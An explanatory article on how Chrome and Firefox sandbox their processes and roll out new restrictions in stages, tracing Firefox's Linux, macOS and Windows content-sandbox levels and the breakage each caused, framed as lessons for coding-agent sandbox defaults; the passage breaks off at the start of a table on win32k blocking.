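# Staged tightening and compatibility breakage in browser sandbox rollouts, and what they imply for coding-agent defaults

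## How browser sandboxes restrict processes and how a new restriction is released

A browser sandbox is a set of operating-system restrictions on what a process (a running program with its own memory) and the processes it starts can read, write, call or connect to. Mozilla's Firefox and Google's Chrome, which is built on the open-source Chromium project, both run web pages inside sandboxes. Their developers added the restrictions over many years, often one at a time, and repeatedly withdrew one when something stopped working. The browser rollouts therefore provide a long record of what strict settings break for the makers of command-line coding agents, in which a language model edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine, who now have to decide how strict their default sandbox should be.

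Browsers need sandboxes because they run code and parse files from strangers. Chrome's JavaScript engine and its C and C++ parsers may contain bugs that let a malicious site run its own code, as Chromium's *chrome://sandbox Diagnostics for Windows* (2020) explains. Without a sandbox, that code could do anything Chrome can, including reading the user's files. Careful programming and testing are the first defence, and the sandbox limits the damage when they miss a bug.

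### Separate processes and the broker

Operating systems apply these restrictions to whole processes, so to restrict a web page's code, developers have to run it in a separate process from the code that manages the user's profile and downloads. An attacker who takes over the page's process then gets only that process's rights.

The page's code runs in a content process, which Chromium calls the renderer. A GPU process communicates with the graphics driver for the rest of the browser. Chromium also has utility processes, each of which hosts one service, such as audio or printing. The main process, called the browser process in Chromium and the parent process in Firefox, starts all the others and runs without a sandbox, with the user's full rights.

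Restricted processes still need fonts, temporary files and network data, which they request from the main process, which acts as a broker. Chromium's *Sandbox* describes how this works on Windows. The sandbox library patches selected Windows functions inside the restricted process so that calls, such as one to open a file, go to the broker over a private channel. The broker checks the call against a policy, makes the call itself if a rule allows it, and returns the result. One rule in Chrome 80 let renderers read the system's font folder. Developers use the term "remoting" for moving an operation out of the restricted process in this way.

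The arrangement's security depends on the broker's checks. If they are lax, a compromised child process can get a sensitive file by requesting it, as Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/Process model* points out. Chromium includes the patched functions, which add no security, so that code its developers cannot rewrite keeps working under the restrictions.

All the code in a process runs under the same restrictions, so those restrictions must allow whatever access the most demanding part needs. Developers therefore split the browser into more processes to separate code that needs more access from the rest. Firefox loads pages from the user's own disk in a separate, less restricted content process, which lets Mozilla deny ordinary content processes direct access to local files. Firefox also runs the libraries for virtual-reality headsets in their own process so that the GPU process can have tighter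 restrictions, according to Mozilla's *Process Model*.

The parts of one browser can therefore have sandboxes that differ widely in strictness. In Chrome 80, released in February 2020, renderers had the strictest sandbox, the GPU process had a looser one, and the network service, which handles connections, had none on Windows. The Chromium project said such gaps existed because some services had only recently moved out of the browser process, and it planned to tighten their sandboxes gradually.

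### Restrictions on Windows, Linux and macOS

Both browsers combine several mechanisms on each operating system. Some control access to files and devices, while others limit system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system's core, the kernel. Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox* and *Linux Sandboxing* document the Linux mechanisms, and Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox* lists what Firefox's content processes may not do on Linux and macOS.

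| System | Mechanism | What it does | Example of a blocked action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Access token | Records a process's identity and rights; a restricted token removes some of them | Opening the user's documents |
| Windows | Job object | Sets limits on matters that have no permissions of their own | Reading the clipboard |
| Windows | Integrity level | Stops a lower-labelled process from modifying higher-labelled objects | Changing a file in the user's documents folder |
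| Windows | AppContainer | Denies resources not granted by name | Connecting to the internet without the matching capability |
| Windows | LPAC, a stricter AppContainer | Ignores the permissions that ordinary AppContainers receive | Reading the browser's own program files, unless the installer has granted access |
| Windows | win32k blocking | Closes off the part of the kernel that serves window and graphics calls | Creating a window |
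| Linux | Namespaces | Give a process its own, nearly empty view of the system | Seeing other programs' processes |
| Linux | seccomp-bpf | Runs a filter on every system call | Starting a new process |
| Linux | File broker | Opens files for the restricted process, from permitted paths only | Reading a private file in the home directory |
| macOS | Seatbelt rules | Deny everything, then allow listed resources | Using the camera |

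No single mechanism covers everything. A restricted token does not protect files on a FAT32 drive, because those files have no permissions to check. On Linux, a system call filter cannot easily separate harmless uses of a call from harmful ones. For example, a process can use the call that opens files to reach into another process through the special /proc directory. Chromium therefore uses namespaces to keep processes away from each other and seccomp-bpf to reduce how much of the kernel an attacker can reach.

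Sandboxes also differ in when they restrict a process. A restricted Windows process starts with nearly the user's normal rights, because the system's program loader accesses many undocumented resources during startup. Once initialised, the process gives up those rights and cannot get them back. Chromium on macOS long had a similar unrestricted "warm-up" phase. *Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc* (kerrnel and rsesek) describes its replacement, which applies the sandbox first because Apple's frameworks acquired an unknown set of resources during the warm-up, and that set changed with every macOS update.

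### Why a new restriction breaks existing software

Chromium's sandbox design assumes that non-malicious code does not try to access resources it cannot obtain. Developers can write new code to fit that assumption, but code that ran for years without a sandbox is harder to make fit, because it opens files, loads drivers and makes system calls that nobody had a reason to list.

Chromium warns that the seccomp-bpf list must include every system call the process could make, even from code the browser's developers did not write, such as graphics drivers and shared system libraries. On Windows, security software and other programs also inject their own libraries into the browser's processes. Chromium says an injected library will at best malfunction inside the sandbox and at worst give an attacker a way out.

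A list that is complete today can also go out of date. The Firefox bug report Mozilla's *Crash in [@ __fxstatat]* concerns glib, a library that many Linux desktop programs share. Version 2.66 of glib changed its file calls, and Firefox 80.0.1, which was already released, began to log many sandbox violations. Mozilla's *Crash in [@ __fcntl64_nocancel_adjusted] (F_DUPFD_QUERY)* describes a call by the graphics library Mesa that the sandbox around Firefox's media decoder did not allow. Firefox's daily test build crashes on such a violation, which makes the omission visible to developers. The other builds return an error, and a Mozilla developer expected Mesa to respond by falling back to a different call.

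Developers build the list largely by trial and error. Following Chromium's *The Mac Sandbox*, they start with a policy that denies everything, run the process and log each refusal. For each logged resource, they then grant access, route the request through the broker, or change code that never needed the resource. This finds only the resources that the process requests during the test run, and Chromium's unit tests do not run inside the sandbox. For anything the tests miss, a more permissive profile lowers what kerrnel and rsesek call compatibility risk but raises what they call security risk.

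A restriction can do harm without causing a crash. In an invented example, a helper process on Windows prepares 300 items at startup, at 10 milliseconds each, and saves the results in a cache file in the user's profile. The first start takes three seconds, and later starts read the file and take almost no time. A developer then lowers the process from medium to low integrity. Windows lets a low-integrity process read most files but write only to a few places, such as a folder named LocalLow.

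On the first day nothing changes, because the process can still read the old cache. Some weeks later an update makes the saved results obsolete. The process prepares all 300 items again and tries to save them, but Windows blocks the write. The code ignores the error because it was designed to tolerate a full disk. From then on every start takes three seconds, and the user sees no message. A stricter token that also blocked reading would have exposed the problem on the first day.

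The developer can repair this in several ways. The simplest is to move the cache to LocalLow, but other low-integrity programs can also write there and could plant false entries. The broker could instead open the file and pass the process a handle to it, which keeps the restriction but takes more work. The developer could also withdraw the restriction. Firefox's GPU process had a failure of this kind with its cache of compiled shaders, the small programs that run on a graphics card.

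### From test build to stable release

Developers cannot list every dependency in advance, so they release a restriction in steps and watch what fails. Chrome and Firefox each ship in several parallel versions, called release channels. Chrome's are Canary (built daily with minimal testing), then Dev, Beta and Stable, while Firefox's are Nightly, Beta and Release. New sandbox rules reach Chrome's test channels before Stable, and the Chromium project urges software vendors and companies to test their own products against Dev and Beta.

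The integrity change from the cache example would enter Chromium behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a change on or off without removing its code. Chromium's guidelines require a flag for any change that could affect stability, performance or usability, even a one-line change. If a change may affect performance, its flag starts off and developers run an experiment in which Google's servers turn the flag on for some users and leave it off for a control group. Other risky changes ship turned on, with a flag that Google can use as a kill switch to turn them off remotely.

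Chrome then collects crash reports and measurements such as memory use and page-load time from users who have agreed to send them. Google's *chrome release channels* describes how engineers compare the two groups and turn a feature off if a problem appears. Each new version also goes out in stages, starting with as few as 1 to 5% of a channel's users. Engineers would never find the lost cache from crash counts, but they would find it by comparing startup times if someone had thought to measure them and the experiment ran until the saved results became obsolete.

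Firefox controls a new restriction with a preference, a stored setting that Mozilla can also change remotely for chosen groups of users. Under the current timetable in Mozilla's *Pocket Guide*, code lands in Nightly, moves to Beta at the next two-weekly merge, and spends two weeks there. The new version then goes to 25% of Release users on a Tuesday and to everyone that Thursday. Two days is enough to catch a common crash, but not a fault that appears only after the next driver update.

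Firefox moved from a four-week to a two-week release cycle on 1 September 2026, and Chrome followed a week later with version 153, as *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) announced. The shorter cycle makes each release smaller, so it is easier to find the change that caused a fault. It also halves the time that a restriction spends in Beta, unless its developers hold it back behind a flag. User complaints become harder to interpret, because support questions rise by about 30% in the first ten days after a typical Firefox release, according to Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026), and those ten days now fill most of each cycle.

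Companies get their own control because they run unusual combinations of software and a disruptive change harms them more. Chromium's *Shipping changes that are enterprise-friendly* asks developers to provide an enterprise policy, a setting that lets an administrator force the new behaviour on or off across all of an organisation's machines. The policy overrides Google's remote flag. For a security improvement, the policy can be temporary, lasting three months to a year, and developers state the removal version at the outset. Developers should also announce the change at least three versions before it reaches Stable. Chromium equates that with about three months, but at the new pace three versions take six weeks. An administrator who forces a restriction off has more time to adapt, but also keeps some of the most unusual machines out of the trial.

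When a restriction causes breakage, the fastest remedy is to switch it off. Mozilla prefers this to rushing out a fix because it is less risky and often needs no new build. It is still not instant, because Chrome has to restart before a changed flag takes effect, and Chromium's Windows sandbox cannot add rules to a process that is already running. Alternatively, developers can remove the change from the code and ship a new version, which is called a revert or, at Mozilla, a backout.

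The Chromium project wants new flags removed one or two versions after launch, which can be as little as two weeks at the current release pace. Once a flag is gone, reverting the change becomes the main option, so if a fault surfaces later, as the glib problem did, there may be no flag left to turn the restriction off. Firefox keeps some switches for longer. Users can manually lower the numbered level of its content sandbox, a feature that Mozilla describes as mainly for debugging rollouts, and on Linux they can also exempt individual paths and system calls.

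## Firefox's content-sandbox levels on Linux and macOS

Firefox sets the strictness of its content sandbox with the integer preference `security.sandbox.content.level`. Level 0 means no sandbox, and each higher level adds restrictions. The same level means different things on different operating systems. For example, level 1 blocked network connections on macOS, but Firefox on Linux allowed them until level 4. Windows has a third scheme, which goes up to level 8.

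| Level | What it adds on Linux | What it adds on macOS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A filter on system calls (Nightly 50) | Blocks on file writes, network connections, starting programs and printing |
| 2 | A block on most file writes (Firefox 54) | A block on reading ~/Library and most of the Firefox profile |
| 3 | A block on reading most files (Firefox 57) | A block on reading most files (Firefox 56) |
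| 4 | Blocks on network and local sockets, and a separate root directory (Firefox 60) | None |
| 5 | A block on the display server and graphics drivers (Firefox 99, numbered since 140) | None |
| 6 | Limits on commands to device drivers (after Firefox 140) | None |

Firefox's content-sandbox level began as a yes/no preference called "moreStrict". In 2015, Mozilla developer Bob Owen changed it to an integer so that people could test more settings, and made the same preference apply to every platform. Mozilla's *Change the Content (e10s) moreStrict sandbox pref to an integer* records the change, which landed in Firefox 39.

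The levels serve mainly to debug rollouts, so for most process types Mozilla supports only the current level and the previously released one, and does not guarantee that setting any other number has an effect. If a fault disappears at the previous level, the newest restrictions probably caused it.

In July 2017 Mozilla announced that finer settings would replace the levels, with Firefox 57 as the target. Mozilla added finer settings but kept the levels, and *SandboxSettings.cpp* in the Firefox 148 source code (2026) still reads the level number on all three systems. The day after the announcement, Mozilla documented Linux preferences that exempt individual paths and system calls. Developers later gave some new restrictions their own switches during testing, and in 2025 they folded one of those switches into the numbering as Linux level 5.

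Outside Nightly, Firefox on macOS enforces a minimum sandbox level of 1 even if a user sets a lower number, so users cannot turn the sandbox off by changing the preference. On Linux, users can still choose 0.

### Linux levels 1 and 2: system calls and file writes

A user asked Mozilla for a Linux sandbox in 2012, and level 1 reached Nightly in 2016. Mozilla's report *Enable seccomp-bpf for nightly desktop Firefox content processes on Linux* shows why it took so long. In 2015 a developer explained that the existing filter broke audio but would not stop an attacker. A compromised content process could still write to ~/.bashrc, a script that runs when the user opens a terminal, and so run any code outside the sandbox. The developer found it hard to justify breaking features for so little security. An earlier comment in the same report favoured applying the weak filter so that unexpected breakage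 would appear sooner.

Julian Hector eventually turned on a permissive filter in Mozilla's Firefox Nightly. Users could turn it off through the level preference, and he planned to shorten the list of allowed system calls once the browser ran stably. Colleagues backed the change out twice, first because it failed a code check and then because it failed automated tests. A log from those tests showed that the filter had killed a process for calling getrandom, which supplies random numbers. Firefox did not make that call on the developers' own computers, and one developer guessed that the test machines had a slightly different C library. The third attempt allowed getrandom and stayed in.

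Level 2 followed in October 2016. In *Linux content sandbox tightened*, Pascutto (2016) told other Mozilla developers that content processes could now write only to shared memory and the system's temporary folder. Pascutto expected trouble from extensions that wrote files and from outside libraries that Firefox loaded into the content process, including GTK, which draws windows and buttons on many Linux desktops, and PulseAudio, which handles sound. Within days a colleague reported that the restriction had disabled ALSA, an older sound system that Mozilla had just turned off by default but that some users still needed. Developers fixed this by allowing access to the sound devices.

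Setting the level back to 1 caused a failure even sooner. A developer tried it on the day of the announcement, and Firefox crashed at startup. At level 2, the broker handled file calls for the content process. Level 1 had no broker, so the filter had to allow those calls directly, but several were missing from its list. Mozilla's *content-process startup crash, with "Sandbox* records that Pascutto added them.

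In 2017 Mozilla removed a testing option for a "strict" content sandbox because it set level 1, and Nightly's default had already risen to 2. Mozilla has since removed level 1 from Linux, describing it as "trivially escapable" and its extra code as untested. A user who sets 1 now gets 2. Keeping an old level usable means testing a second configuration after every change, which helps to explain why Mozilla supports so few levels.

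According to Mozilla, level 2 of the Linux content sandbox reached the Release channel in Firefox 54. It was apparently the first level that Linux users on that channel received, because gHacks' *How to change Firefox's Sandbox security level* listed no Linux content sandbox outside Nightly when Nightly had level 2.

### Linux level 3: file reads

Level 3 was in Nightly by July 2017 and reached Release with Firefox 57 that November. It stops content processes from reading most files, including private files in the home directory and the Firefox profile. *Linux sandboxing improvements in Firefox 57* (2017) explains that Mozilla could not block all reading because Firefox still used GTK to draw the buttons and text boxes on web pages in the desktop's theme, and GTK had to read theme files. Mozilla chose to ship the restriction with exceptions for specific locations instead of waiting until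 it had reworked that code. It made similar exceptions for PulseAudio, the video library ffmpeg, and WebGL, which lets pages draw 3D graphics.

Mozilla knew of one remaining fault at release. Fonts could appear blank on web pages if the user's system looked for them in the folder that also held downloads. Testers had found another fault in Nightly. One user stored the folder containing userContent.css, a file that restyles web pages, elsewhere and used a symbolic link to it. The sandbox blocked the file, and the custom styles stopped working without an error on the page. Pascutto fixed this before level 3 reached Release, according to Mozilla's *userContent.css gets blocked with sandbox level 3 on Linux*.

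The list of exceptions has grown since. The source code that Mozilla had in April 2026 gives the reason for many of them, and some apply only at lower levels:

| Setup | What the content process may access | Where the exception applies |
|---|---|---|
| ALSA sound | Sound devices | Below level 4 |
| PulseAudio sound | Shared memory, its runtime folder and the machine's ID | Below level 4 |
| NVIDIA PRIME, for computers with two graphics chips | The list of loaded kernel modules | Below level 5 |
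| AMDGPU-PRO, an AMD driver that crashed without access | Product names and driver information | Below level 5 |
| Nix, which stores software in its own directory | Everything in /nix/store, where fonts may be | All levels |
| Snap, a package format that confines programs | Files in the package's own directory | All levels |
| dconf, which stores desktop settings | A small area of shared memory | All levels |

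Some repairs adapt to the user's system. Firefox reads the system's library configuration and allows the folders named there, so a distribution that keeps its libraries in an unusual place needs no special rule. Other repairs allow only part of what the original call can do. The graphics library Mesa uses a call that can compare two processes, and Mozilla allows it only when a process compares itself with itself. On systems built on musl, a small C library, the sandbox replaces an old call for sending signals with a newer one that reaches only threads in the same process.

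The exceptions also weaken the restriction. *Linux sandboxing improvements in Firefox 57* said that even a compromised Firefox could no longer read private information in the home directory. In the April 2026 source, content processes can normally read ~/.config and ~/.local/share, where many other programs keep settings and data. Mozilla added a separate rule to deny access to ~/.config/mozilla, because the broad permission would have opened that folder too.

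### Linux level 4: network and local services

At level 3, a content process could still connect to the internet and, through local sockets, to other programs on the same computer. PulseAudio needed those sockets, and it needed to change file permissions and check whether other programs were still using its shared memory. Moving audio out of the content process would remove all three needs. The move was difficult because sound must arrive without noticeable delay, and in 2015 no other operating system needed the change.

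While that work continued, Firefox 55 stopped content processes from accepting incoming connections, because audio still needed only outgoing ones, according to Mozilla's *Remove socket bind/listen/accept from Desktop Linux content processes*.

Once Firefox could play sound through another process, Mozilla completed the restriction in Firefox 60, released in May 2018. Mozilla's *Remove socket creation/connect from Desktop Linux content processes* introduced level 4, which blocked the remaining socket calls. Jed Davis added a separate network namespace in another change "so we can bisect anything that breaks" (*Unshare network namespace in sandboxed Linux content processes*), meaning that developers could test intermediate builds to find the change that caused a fault. A third change used chroot to give the content process its own root directory, which was possible only because the broker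 now handled all its file access. Mozilla's *Remove PulseAudio-related content sandbox rules* also set out to remove the permissions that only PulseAudio had needed.

A content process can no longer bypass a proxy server the user has set up, as OSNews reported. Some code in the process, including X11 libraries and remnants of Firefox's video-calling code, still tries to open network connections. The filter returns an ordinary "not supported" error for these known but unnecessary calls, so they do not crash the process.

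Mozilla also lists restrictions on System V IPC, an old way for programs to share memory and messages, but incorrectly puts them under level 4. Davis corrected the same mistake in Mozilla's *firefox.js comments are outdated*, explaining that Firefox applies those restrictions from level 1 unless it detects software that needs System V IPC.

Level 4 conflicted with AppArmor, which some users already ran to confine the whole browser. Firefox creates its namespaces through a Linux feature called unprivileged user namespaces. AppArmor, which limits each program according to a written profile, treated the new namespaces as a request for administrator-like rights. According to a reply in the mailing-list thread *Firefox 60 sys_admin capability*, the only remedy at the time was to grant those rights, so users had to loosen AppArmor's restrictions for Firefox's own sandbox to work.

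Firefox loses both the namespaces and the chroot inside Flatpak, a package format with its own sandbox, and on distributions that disable user namespaces. Two computers can therefore show the same sandbox level while one has fewer restrictions. The system call filter and file broker still work in these cases, and a Mozilla developer objected to a claim that "most" of the sandbox was missing. Chrome is designed to use either namespaces or a helper program with administrator rights, but Mozilla does not want to ship such a helper. Firefox also automatically drops from level 4 or higher to level 3 if audio still runs inside the content process.

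### macOS levels 1 to 3

The three macOS levels differ only in which files a content process can read. Level 1 lets it read everything. Level 2 blocks the user's Library folder, where programs keep their data, and the Firefox profile except for two subfolders. Level 3 lets it read only listed locations, mainly system files and fonts.

Level 3 landed in the development code in mid-2017. The Mozilla sandbox team's notes (Mozilla, 2017) list several faults from around that time, most involving extensions. Firefox's screenshot tool lost its button icons, built-in extensions failed to load in developers' own builds, and extension authors could not load unpacked extensions for testing. Mozilla was moving the loading of extension files out of the content process and had to correct that code. The notes also list a fix for a test version of macOS High Sierra, on which YouTube had no sound and Netflix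 had no sound or video.

Level 3 also depended on the separate content process for pages from the user's disk. A Mozilla developer had thought this separation was probably the only way on any operating system to block file reads for websites.

Developers also replaced a list of forbidden files with a list of permitted ones. Mozilla's reviewer welcomed the change but asked for a manual test of printing at level 3. Level 3 then shipped in Firefox 56, one version before its Linux counterpart.

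The macOS rules have their own exceptions. Some users have third-party font managers that keep fonts in unusual folders. The macOS font service issues a temporary permission for each such font, and the sandbox accepts these permissions, so Mozilla doesn't have to list the folders in the rules. Content processes can also still read the computer's network name. A comment in the source calls that information arguably sensitive, but Firefox's tests hang without access to it.

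In 2018 the Mozilla developer Alex Gaynor proposed dropping sandbox levels on macOS (*Stop using the sandbox levels prefs on macOS*). Gaynor knew of no remaining reason to lower the level, and developers generally debugged by turning the whole sandbox off. New restrictions could have their own preferences until they became the default. Mozilla later described levels 1 and 2 as unsupported and due for removal, but both were still in the source code in April 2026.

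### Exempting one path or system call

On Linux, three preferences let users keep an unusual setup working without lowering the sandbox level. `security.sandbox.content.read_path_whitelist` and `security.sandbox.content.write_path_whitelist` list additional paths that content processes may read or write. A path that ends in a slash covers everything below it. `security.sandbox.content.syscall_whitelist` lists the numbers of additional system calls that content processes may make. Distributions can also set these preferences instead of building a modified Firefox.

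Suppose a user keeps fonts in /data/fonts, and web pages show blank text. Lowering the level from 6 to 2 would make the fonts load, but it would also let every content process connect to the network, use the graphics drivers, and read any file the user can read. Adding /data/fonts/ to the read list instead gives content processes read access to that folder and leaves the other restrictions in place.

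*Linux sandboxing improvements in Firefox 57* recommends lowering the sandbox level only as a quick check of whether the sandbox is causing a fault. If the fault disappears, the user should restore the default level and restart Firefox with the environment variable `MOZ_SANDBOX_LOGGING=1`. The log shows which accesses the sandbox denied, and the user can exempt the missing path and report the bug so that Mozilla can fix it for everyone. Mozilla warns against exempting folders that contain personal information. It says users should almost never need to exempt a system call, and asks anyone who does to report it.

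The procedure suits people who already suspect the sandbox is the cause. Someone who sees only blank text has no obvious reason to check a sandbox log, so most users depend on Mozilla to add the exception by default.

### Removing access to the display server

After level 4, Linux content processes could still connect to X11, the system that many Linux desktops use to display windows. X11 lets any connected program interfere with any other program's windows, so an attacker who controlled a content process could use X11 to reach outside the sandbox. The corresponding service on macOS is WindowServer. Content processes needed access to these services because they drew graphics and form controls themselves.

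Mozilla spent about four years moving this work elsewhere, partly so that it could also block win32k on Windows. The GPU process took over drawing pages, and WebGL commands went to another process that checked them before they reached the graphics driver. Form controls were harder to move because they come in many sizes and styles and must respond to the user immediately. Firefox now draws them itself in one style for all platforms. This changed the look of pages without their own styling, and Mozilla acknowledged that some people prefer the native look.

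An early Linux version of the restriction shows why this work had to come first. In June 2020 developers added an experimental preference, off by default, that cut the connection to X11. It broke WebGL and the Flash plug-in and required Firefox's new form controls. Erli (2020) withdrew the change after an automated test failed, as recorded in *Backed out 4 changesets (bug 1644917, bug 1640345) for causing failures*.

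Mozilla blocked access to WindowServer on macOS in Firefox 95 and removed the X11 connection on Linux in Firefox 99. The macOS restriction also made processes start about 30 to 70% faster. Mozilla does not describe how it measured this, but the result shows that a stricter sandbox can improve performance when it removes unneeded work.

Mozilla's *Convert `security.sandbox.content.headless` into Linux content sandbox level 5* (Davis, 2025) turned the separate Linux preference into level 5. The immediate reason was a planned level 6, which restricts ioctl, the system call that sends commands to device drivers. Graphics drivers rely heavily on ioctl, so level 6 could work only once those drivers no longer ran in the content process.

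Davis first planned to leave the sandbox at level 4 for users who had switched off the old preference. Another developer, Tom Schuster, objected that Mozilla did not know why they had switched it off and that the reason might no longer apply. Davis agreed, so the change in Firefox 140 cancelled the old opt-outs. Users who still had a problem could lower the level again, but Davis asked them to report the bug and to avoid lowering the level if they could.

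The code now also includes level 6, which Firefox turns off in safe mode (its troubleshooting mode) until developers have tested it further. A reply in the Firefox support thread *Sandbox how many levels are there?*, from around version 136, gave 4 as the Linux default. In a 2026 forum thread, *Firefox in Flatbak shows sandbox level 6*, a Linux Mint user found the preference set to 6. The user had been changing other security settings, so this is weak evidence. Together with the source code, though, it suggests the default is now 6.

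## Firefox's content-sandbox levels on Windows and the blocking of graphics system calls

Firefox has more content-sandbox levels on Windows than on any other operating system. Mozilla built them on Chromium's Windows sandbox library, so the settings inside each level use Chromium's names, such as USER_LIMITED for one kind of restricted access token. Level 8 became the default in February 2025, about ten years after Mozilla's first, very weak restriction.

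| Level | Main restriction it adds | Release version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low integrity | 55 or earlier |
| 2 | A slightly restricted token and job object | 55 or earlier |
| 3 | A token that cannot read the user's own files (USER_LIMITED), and a stricter job object | 56 |
| 4 | The strictest job object | 58 |
| 5 | A separate desktop | 60 |
| 6 | Fixes for two ways out of the sandbox | 76 |
| 7 | Untrusted integrity | 128 |
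| 8 | A token that cannot read most other files either (USER_RESTRICTED) | 135 |

A separate Firefox preference controls the block on win32k, the part of the Windows kernel that handles window and graphics calls. The block shipped in Firefox 100, after level 6 and before level 7.

### The first restrictions

In the code for Firefox 37, Mozilla removed administrator rights from the content process. Mozilla's *Use the USER_NON_ADMIN access token by default for the Windows content sandbox* describes this as the only restriction that developers believed they could apply without breaking anything. But the process that makes thumbnails of web pages failed to start on 64-bit Windows XP. Mozilla then limited the whole sandbox to Nightly, because such a weak policy gave no real benefit to justify the risk of crashes.

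Mozilla's *Change the default Windows content sandbox to low integrity* moved Nightly's content processes to low integrity in Firefox 40. Its *Move to using USER_INTERACTIVE and JOB_INTERACTIVE* gave them a tighter token and job object in Firefox 44. The level number for low integrity changed from 1 to 0 during this period and was 1 again by Firefox 49, so a level named in a 2015 bug report may not match the table above.

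Firefox's sandbox had problems with network drives at least three times. After an update to Chromium's library, processes with a restricted token could not open pages stored on such drives, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 51 (*Network Drive file:// URLs not accessible with USER_NON_ADMIN token after chromium update*). Running Firefox itself from some network drives also failed until Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 55 (*Running Firefox from some network drives fails*). In December 2017, Firefox again failed to finish starting from a network drive. Owen blamed a setting that stops a process from loading program libraries with a low integrity label (Mozilla team notes, *Security/Sandbox/2017-12-07*, 2017). Each fix dealt with one mechanism, and a later restriction used a different one.

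Some faults reached ordinary users. Mozilla's *[e10s] Local HTML cannot be opened in Firefox 50* describes a user who could no longer open a home-made HTML page from the Downloads folder. Release managers accepted the fix for the test channels but not for the version already on the Release channel.

### Level 0 and the minimum level

In 2016 Mozilla wanted to be able to compare Beta users who had the content sandbox with those who did not. Such experiments used add-ons that changed preferences for selected users, so developers needed a preference value that turned the sandbox off. At the time, level 0 still applied a few restrictions. Owen first planned to use a negative number for "off", then decided that 0 was more intuitive. Mozilla's *Make a 0 security.sandbox.content.level turn off the content process sandbox* landed in Firefox 49.

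The reviewer, Tim Abraldes, was nervous about a preference in Release versions that could remove the sandbox altogether, and suggested that 0 select the default level. Owen replied that the existing level 0 was not a credible sandbox, and that Mozilla would enforce a minimum once it was ready to ship "for real", as it had already done for plug-ins. Abraldes then approved the change.

Alex Gaynor hard-coded a minimum sandbox level of 1 for Windows and macOS in Firefox 55, later than Owen had planned. Mozilla's *Hard code the lowest allowable content process sandbox at level 1* explains that users might otherwise turn the sandbox off by accident or be tricked into doing so. Mozilla had shipped level 1 on macOS in Firefox 52, so for three versions changing a preference could turn off a sandbox that was already in use.

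Because Firefox enforces a minimum sandbox level, the level a user sets can differ from the one in force. Gaynor therefore added an "effective" level, which Firefox reports in its usage data and displays next to the preference on its troubleshooting page. Otherwise, a developer who saw the preference set to 0 in a bug report might wrongly rule out the sandbox as the cause.

Mozilla has since raised the minimum content-sandbox level on Windows to 6, on both Nightly and Release. Developers can still turn the sandbox off by starting Firefox with the environment variable `MOZ_DISABLE_CONTENT_SANDBOX`, which is harder to do by accident than changing a preference.

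### Levels 3 to 5: the user's files and a separate desktop

A Windows access token lists identifiers for the user's account and for groups such as Users and Everyone. A restricted token has a second, shorter list, and Windows grants access only if the request passes a check against each list. At level 3, Mozilla left the user's account off the second list. Files in the home folder are normally accessible to that account but not to the wider groups, so the content process could no longer read them. Mozilla's *Implement Windows Level 3 content process sandbox* added exceptions for two folders in the Firefox profile and for a temporary folder.

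Removing the account from the list also caused a memory leak of 248 bytes in automated accessibility tests. Owen at first set the tests to tolerate that amount, and the reviewer agreed because the leak affected one small set of tests on one operating system. Other leaks appeared as soon as the change landed, and Mozilla backed it out. According to Mozilla's *Enable Windows level 3 content process sandbox by default on Nightly*, Owen concluded that the problem was more serious than it had seemed and fixed it before trying again.

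Level 3 shipped in Firefox 56. It broke sound over Remote Desktop, and users were still complaining in December 2017. It also disrupted an unrelated program. A programmer reported that an application that had worked for years sometimes treated the Windows desktop as invisible when Firefox 56 was running. Owen closed the report, believing that the application injected code into Firefox, but reopened it after the programmer explained and supplied a test program.

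The cause was a job-object setting that stops a process from using other programs' windows. Owen suspected a bug in Windows. The fault disappeared under stricter settings, which explained why Chrome did not trigger it, according to Mozilla's *Sandbox security level 3 makes GetClipBox WinAPI function to return NULLREGION*. Adding restrictions in steps makes a fault easier to trace, but here it also gave Firefox a combination of settings that Chrome did not use, and only that combination had the fault.

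The stricter setting that fixed the fault gave the content process a separate desktop. In Windows, a desktop is a container for windows, and programs on the same desktop can send messages to each other's windows. A content process on its own desktop cannot use such messages to manipulate the user's other programs.

Owen proposed an alternate desktop for the content sandbox in 2015. In a Nightly build, an early version stopped Firefox from drawing buttons and text boxes in the Windows style. Chromium's sandbox library also could not give one process a desktop inside a separate window station, the container for desktops, while another process used the normal station. Gaynor changed the library in 2017, but media plug-in processes then failed to report that they had started, because the new desktop's integrity label was too high for them. After Gaynor fixed that, the desktop reached Nightly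 in Firefox 57 as level 4. Mozilla's *Use an alternate desktop for the Windows content sandbox by default* attributes the level number to Owen's view that the team should use the levels to control rollouts while it still had them. Owen knew that the team wanted to abolish them.

Crashes rose on Nightly and Beta. Mozilla's *Revert Windows sandbox in 57 to level 3* explains that Beta returned to level 3 while Nightly stayed at 4, partly to see whether the crashes would stop. Owen reproduced one of the crashes with Webroot SecureAnywhere, an antivirus product. The libraries that such products inject also caused problems for Chrome 78 in 2019.

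Mozilla responded by blocking particular libraries from loading in the restricted processes, first Webroot's and then Symantec's. Mozilla (2017) noted fewer crashes in early November 2017, although Owen expected a "long tail" of other antivirus products to keep causing them. Developers blocked two more libraries and sent level 4 back to Beta under Mozilla's *Let level 4 for the Windows content sandbox ride again*. By 16 November the crashes had spiked again, according to Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/2017-11-16* (2017).

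The blocking then caused problems, and after several reports, including one from a user of ESET's antivirus software, Owen limited part of it to Nightly. Mozilla knew of only one fault that this part was needed to fix, and that fault occurred only with the separate desktop, which was also still limited to Nightly.

Mozilla eventually moved the separate desktop to level 5 so that the rest of level 4 could ship in Firefox 58. Level 4 still included a setting, introduced in Mozilla's *Increase content sandbox job level to JOB_LOCKDOWN*, that ends a crashing process without showing a Windows error window. The developer who added the setting doubted that it had any effect.

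Level 5, which runs the content process on an alternate desktop, shipped in Firefox 60 after Mozilla changed the process's code. Mozilla's *Let level 5 (Alternate Desktop) for the Windows content sandbox ride* explains that the process no longer created a hidden window to receive messages and handled Windows events only where Windows required it. Firefox still crashed for some users because it could not place the process on the alternate desktop. Mozilla replaced the crash with a warning, so those users got a working browser without the restriction.

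### Blocking win32k

A content process on its own desktop could still call win32k. Attackers have often used bugs in it to get from a sandboxed process into the kernel. Microsoft moved much of this graphics code into the kernel in the 1990s to make it faster, and probably never designed it to face hostile programs. Since Windows 8, a process can give up all access to win32k, but it can then no longer draw, manage windows or process input by itself. Mozilla therefore had to replace every use of those calls in the content process before blocking them.

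| What needed win32k | Mozilla's remedy | How it works |
|---|---|---|
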